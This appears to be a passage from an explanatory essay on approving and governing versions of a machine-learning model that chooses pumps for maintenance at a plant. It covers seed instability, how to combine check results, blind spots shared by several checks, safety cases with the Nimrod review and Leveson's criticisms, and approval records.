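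If a logistic regression costs the plant about as much as a neural network on the test records, there is good reason to prefer the simpler model, because its results don't depend on a random seed. Fixing the neural network's seed makes its result reproducible but doesn't solve the problem, because the decisions still depend on an arbitrary number.

### Flips that are harmless or useful

For most pumps, it doesn't matter which of two similar ones goes to the workshop, because only total cost matters to the plant. The weighting by cost already allows for this. Such differences matter much more when the decisions affect people. Two credit models may be equally profitable for a bank, but an applicant whom one accepts and the other rejects has good reason to complain if only the seed made the difference. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026)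 argues that disagreement between retrained models is a suitable way to measure how well a system works for an individual.

People may also correct some flips before they take effect. A mechanic who checks a pump's history might leave the pump in place whichever model listed it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research has rarely tested whether differences between models reach the final decisions. The plant can test this by giving lists from different retrained models to two groups of mechanics. If the groups' final removals differ as much as the lists do, human review isn't reducing the instability.

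Some changed decisions are corrections, so a limit on all changes would make the plant keep old mistakes. Suppose an update catches 14 failures that the approved version missed, but misses 4 that it caught. The plant should accept the 14 corrections and investigate the 4 new misses, but it should first check how much of the change could be noise. If the update and the approved version disagree about 60 pumps, and retraining the approved version with a new random seed changes 50 decisions, the new data may have contributed very little.

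## Combining the results into one decision

The board must approve or reject the candidate using a monthly loss, a count of broken rules, the panel's objections and a flip rate. It could require the candidate to pass every check, combine the results into a weighted score, or ask for a written argument about what the results establish together.

### Passing every check or earning a good average

Requiring a pass on every check is simple and leaves no room to negotiate over a failure, but each extra check rejects more good candidates. Ten independent checks that each wrongly reject 5 per cent of good candidates would reject 40 per cent of them in total, and the board would probably respond by lowering the pass marks.

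A weighted score reflects how well a candidate did on each check, so an excellent version can still pass after narrowly failing one. Suppose the plant marks each check out of 100, gives the performance test half the weight and the other two checks a quarter each, and sets the pass mark at 80. A candidate that scores 80 on every check just passes. A second candidate scores 95 for performance, 60 for knowledge and 85 from the experts, for a weighted average of about 84. It lost marks on the knowledge check because it left a pump with a 130-degree bearing in place, violating a rule that allows no exceptions. It still ranks above the first candidate, which broke no such rule.

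The plant made that rule inviolable because it did not want to accept the harm in exchange for money, but averaging the results allows that exchange. The performance score is also poor evidence about this danger, because mechanics remove such pumps early and the test records contain little about what happens when they don't.

Technical measures can hide failures in the same way. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for a car's stop-sign detector. It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Developers usually measure such a detector by its mean average precision, a single number that blends all three qualities. The example sets a minimum of 0.90, but the developers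 must then show that a detector with that score meets each requirement.

Some researchers have also proposed calculating an overall confidence figure for a safety argument. NASA (2016) reviewed these methods and found that they can give implausible results.

A score is still useful for choosing between candidates that have met every hard requirement. The plant could reject any candidate that breaks an inviolable rule or hard limit, or that fails to beat the pass mark for operational loss. It would investigate if a candidate breached an advisory rule too often or a reviewer objected. If several candidates remained, it would pick the one with the lowest loss.

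### How many bad versions get through

Suppose each of the three checks misses 20 per cent of bad versions and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good ones. If their errors are independent, a bad version has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of passing all three, and a good version has about a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of failing at least one.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of bad versions have a fault that none of the checks can detect. Each check still misses 20 per cent overall, so it must miss one in nine of the remaining bad versions. The share that passes all three is

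$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 = 0.101$$

or about 10 per cent. That is nearly 13 times as many as before, although each check looks exactly as good when the plant tests it separately.

| Rule for approval | Bad versions approved, independent checks | Bad versions approved, 10% invisible to all | Good versions refused, independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks pass | 0.8% | 10.1% | 14.3% |
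| At least two pass | 10.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| At least one passes | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring a candidate to pass all three checks can cost more than requiring two. Suppose the checks are independent and 20 of every 100 candidates are bad. Suppose also that wrongly refusing a good candidate costs 320 units because it delays the candidate by two months, and that accepting a bad one costs 700 because it causes an extra missed failure a month for seven months. Requiring three passes would then cost the plant about 3,800 units per 100 candidates, and requiring two would cost about 1,600. The stricter rule becomes cheaper only if accepting a bad candidate costs more than about 1,800 units. This is a good reason to investigate a single ordinary failed check before refusing the candidate, but it doesn't apply to faults that could scald someone.

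More checks of the same kind would barely help with the invisible faults. A fourth check that missed the same faults would leave the share of bad versions approved at 10.0 per cent. A much weaker fourth check that caught half of bad versions, including half of those with invisible faults, would cut it to about 5 per cent.

The plant can estimate how often all three checks miss the same bad version by building bad versions on purpose and counting how many pass all three. If none of 30 passes, the rule of three puts the joint miss rate below about 10 per cent. Full expert reviews of 30 versions would take each reviewer more than 1,000 hours, so the panel would need a shortened review. As in the panel's own test, planted faults include only those that someone thought of. This limit matters more here because a fault that all three checks miss is likely to be one that nobody thought of.

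### Where shared blind spots come from

Involving several organisations in a safety assessment gives little protection if they all start from the same assumption. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the written argument for the aircraft's safety had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

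At the pump plant, the most obvious shared source of error is the data. The early removals that made very strong vibration look safe bias the model and the performance test in the same way, and reviewers who study graphs of the same records may also conclude that such vibration is safe.

The same people may also write the rules and review the output. If the mechanics all believe that a new ceramic seal never fails, they won't write a rule about it or question a model that leaves it out.

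The third source is operating conditions that everyone takes for granted, such as the weekly inspections that make hot fluid look protective. If nobody has written a rule about hot fluid, a model that relies on this pattern may pass all three checks and then become dangerous when the plant cancels the inspections.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independent testing for more critical models. The test data can come from different hospitals, or the testers from a separate team or organisation. The pump plant could test its model on failures from a sister plant, or on the pump manufacturer's bench tests. It could also keep anyone who wrote the rules off the review panel, and hide the performance score from the panel until its members have recorded their judgements. The panel still needs some local mechanics, because an outsider won't know about the lorries at the loading dock.

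Assumptions shared by all three checks need a different exercise, in which somebody lists them and asks what would happen if each were false. To test the assumption that weekly inspections take place, the testers could look for months when mechanics skipped them and score the model on those months separately.

### Writing the argument down

The Nimrod document was a safety case, a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to responses to industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the fields that now use safety cases include health care and high-rise building safety.

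Hawkins and colleagues describe AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component in six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The table gives a small safety case for the pumps. Its top claim is that using the model will not increase the chance that a pump failure scalds a worker.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
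|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model adds to the danger only by leaving a failing hot pump in place | Hazard analysis by mechanics and safety engineers | Removing a hot pump can also expose a mechanic to the fluid |
| Requirements | Listing every pump with a bearing above 120 degrees, and inspecting all hot pumps on a fixed schedule, controls that danger | Expert review and a simulation using past failures | Engineers set the limit for rubber seals |
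| Data | The records show physical failures, including those that mechanics caught in time | An audit of repair records | Older entries are vague |
| Learning | The training method suits the task and gives stable decisions | The development log and repeated retraining | All retrained models may share an error |
| Verification | The finished system meets the requirements on cases that its developers never saw | The performance test, knowledge check and expert review | The test contains only about five failures of hot pumps |
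| Deployment | The system works on live inputs, and the fallback works | The silent trial and a fallback drill | A supplier may change the sensors |

The fourth column covers rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the claim might not hold. It is there because Stephen Toulmin, the philosopher whose work underlies these arguments, treated rebuttals as part of the argument.

Five hot-pump failures can't show that the model is safe, so the argument depends mainly on the fixed inspections. If a manager later cancels those inspections to save money, a list of passed checks will stay the same, but a reader of the safety case can see that the argument has lost its main support. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of its AI component.

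The argument also needs revision once the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on the map. The original hazard analysis had not included this danger, so the team had to re-evaluate it. AMLAS has also guided work on sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These cases show that people can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it.

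### What critics say about safety cases

The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objections, as Hawkins summarises them, are that people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want, start the safety case after the design is finished, and treat it as paperwork. These objections match much of what went wrong with the Nimrod.

The first problem is probably the hardest to fix. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes, for example, that AI developers who want to show that their model can't carry out cyberattacks may choose test tasks that are less likely to bring out that ability.

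Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, argued that a required process avoids the problem because nobody chooses which evidence to show the regulator. The pump plant can follow this advice by fixing its tests, samples and pass marks in advance. But somebody still has to justify those choices, and there is still little established practice to copy for learned systems.

The results of safety cases are also disputed. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries that had adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He was not neutral, because he had helped to develop the UK's offshore rules. He cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for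 the view that safety cases improve hazard identification and control, but that review covered perceived benefits. He agreed with Leveson that rigorous studies are rare.

Supporters at York concede this too. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and warn of a "crisis of legitimacy". They accept the criticism about confirmation bias but reject the claim that people only write safety cases at the end of development. They also point out that hardly any safety activity has good evidence of its effectiveness, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

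Hawkins's remedy is to stop after each layer of the argument, look for ways it could be wrong and deal with them before continuing. An independent review follows. His insulin pump example shows how the method works but doesn't test whether it reduces bias. The British government also chose reform after the Nimrod accident. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

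Wilkinson's own answer to confirmation bias is to have a regulator challenge the case rigorously. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on regulatory culture as another criticism. The pump plant has no regulator to challenge its model, so it should appoint someone to argue for refusal. A safety manager from another site could spend two days on this, with access to all the evidence.

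A written argument is probably worth the effort for the hot pumps. For the other pumps, where a bad decision only costs money, a one-page list of the claims and doubts should be enough.

### A shorter scheme for each month's decisions

A version passes the gate once, but the plant acts on a new removal list every month. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* offers a simpler scheme that suits individual decisions. In this scheme, three claims support the release of a schedule: feasibility, performance and applicability. A fourth element, recovery, covers what happens if a check fails or the schedule isn't ready in time.

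For the pumps, a list is feasible if it includes every pump with a bearing above 120 degrees and is no longer than the workshop can handle. Its performance is the loss the plant can expect from using it. Applicability is whether the performance evidence covers this month's conditions. During a heatwave hotter than any in the test records, the list might satisfy every rule without any relevant evidence of its performance.

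Recovery is useful only if the plant can produce and check another acceptable list before the workshop needs it. The review found little evidence on this. In one case, planners could review and change schedules, but the company did not report how often they did so or whether they finished in time. The representative studies also gave no direct evidence that a separately written program checked the finished schedule.

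This scheme is quicker to apply than a safety case but doesn't explain why the evidence is good enough. The plant could use it as a monthly checklist and keep the full safety case for when it approves versions. The reviewers also warn that better performance alone does not justify giving a model more authority over what the organisation releases. For example, the pump model beating its pass mark by a wide margin would not be a reason to stop asking mechanics to confirm decisions about hot pumps.

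### When the checks disagree

Suppose the plant's approved version costs 598 units a month and a new candidate costs 520. The candidate breaks the advisory rule about vibration in 62 of 3,510 comparisons, or 1.8 per cent, which is above the limit of 1 per cent. Two of the three reviewers want to approve it and the third wants to refuse it.

The board should first check whether the dispute involves a rule that must never be broken or a hot pump. If it does, the saving is irrelevant until the developers fix the fault. This dispute involves neither, so the board can look at how strong each result is.

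The saving is less certain than it looks. Over ten months, the candidate caught 15 failures that the approved version missed, and the approved version caught 7 that the candidate missed. If the two versions were equally good, the candidate would do at least this well by luck about one time in fifteen.

The board should then ask the reviewers for their reasons instead of counting votes. The two in favour say the candidate has correctly learned that very strong vibration with a cool bearing probably comes from a lorry, because lorries at the loading dock shake the nearby pumps harder than a failing bearing usually does. The third reviewer worries that the candidate applies this pattern to pumps that no lorry passes.

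The testers can settle this by sorting the 62 violations by location. Suppose 48 involve pumps at the dock and 14 involve pumps elsewhere. Then both sides are right, because the rule needs an exception for the dock and the model has a real fault elsewhere. With the exception, the violation rate falls to about 0.4 per cent and the candidate passes, but the board now knows about a fault that could hide a failing pump.

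The board could approve the candidate with a filter that keeps strongly vibrating pumps on the list unless they are at the dock, or send it back so that the developers can add each pump's location to the data. Sending it back seems better, because each month of delay costs only about 78 units, less than one missed failure. If the candidate saved 800 units a month, the filter would be more attractive, but adding it would create a new candidate, and the testers would have to repeat the checks that the filter could affect.

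If no investigation can settle the matter in time, the accountable person has to decide and should record the dissent, along with an observation that would show the dissenter was right. For example, the plant might agree to suspend the new version if two strongly vibrating pumps away from the dock fail within three months of the model leaving them in place.

### The approval record

The board should put its decision on a page or two that the workshop can actually use. A record for a later version of the pump model might look like this:

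| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 9, identified by a checksum of its parameters, with its 2 per cent threshold, input code, bearing filter and software libraries |
| Permitted conditions | The pump makes in the training records, the present sensor firmware, weekly inspection of hot pumps, and no learning in service |
| Limits | The model recommends removals, and a mechanic confirms every decision about a hot pump |
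| Fallback | Model 8 while its approval lasts, then the original inspection routine |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027 or after 12,000 decisions, whichever comes first |
| Accountable person | The operations director, by name, with a named deputy |
| Open doubts | Few failures of hot pumps in the test, and one reviewer's concern about vibration |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. The code almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The version entry has to cover the surrounding software as well as the model. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the car runs the detector with a lighter software library than the developers used. This library stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers have to repeat the tests on the car's own hardware.

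AMLAS includes a log of the assumptions behind deployment, and the plant should assign a person or an alarm to monitor each permitted condition. If nobody checks whether the weekly inspections still happen, the plant can't know whether the approval still applies. The record also bans in-service learning, which Adelard, like the FAA, considers too hard to assure in most cases.

When an approval expires, the system should automatically stop issuing lists, because a busy plant will otherwise keep using it. Model 8 can take over only if its approval is still valid. Otherwise the plant has to return to its original inspection routine of 758 units a month, which gives managers a good reason to schedule the next review on time.

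The accountable person needs the authority to suspend the system immediately, without asking the team that built it. The Nimrod reforms included a new structure of duty holders. At the pump plant, the operations director should sign the record only after reading the unresolved doubts, and the next review should start with those doubts.
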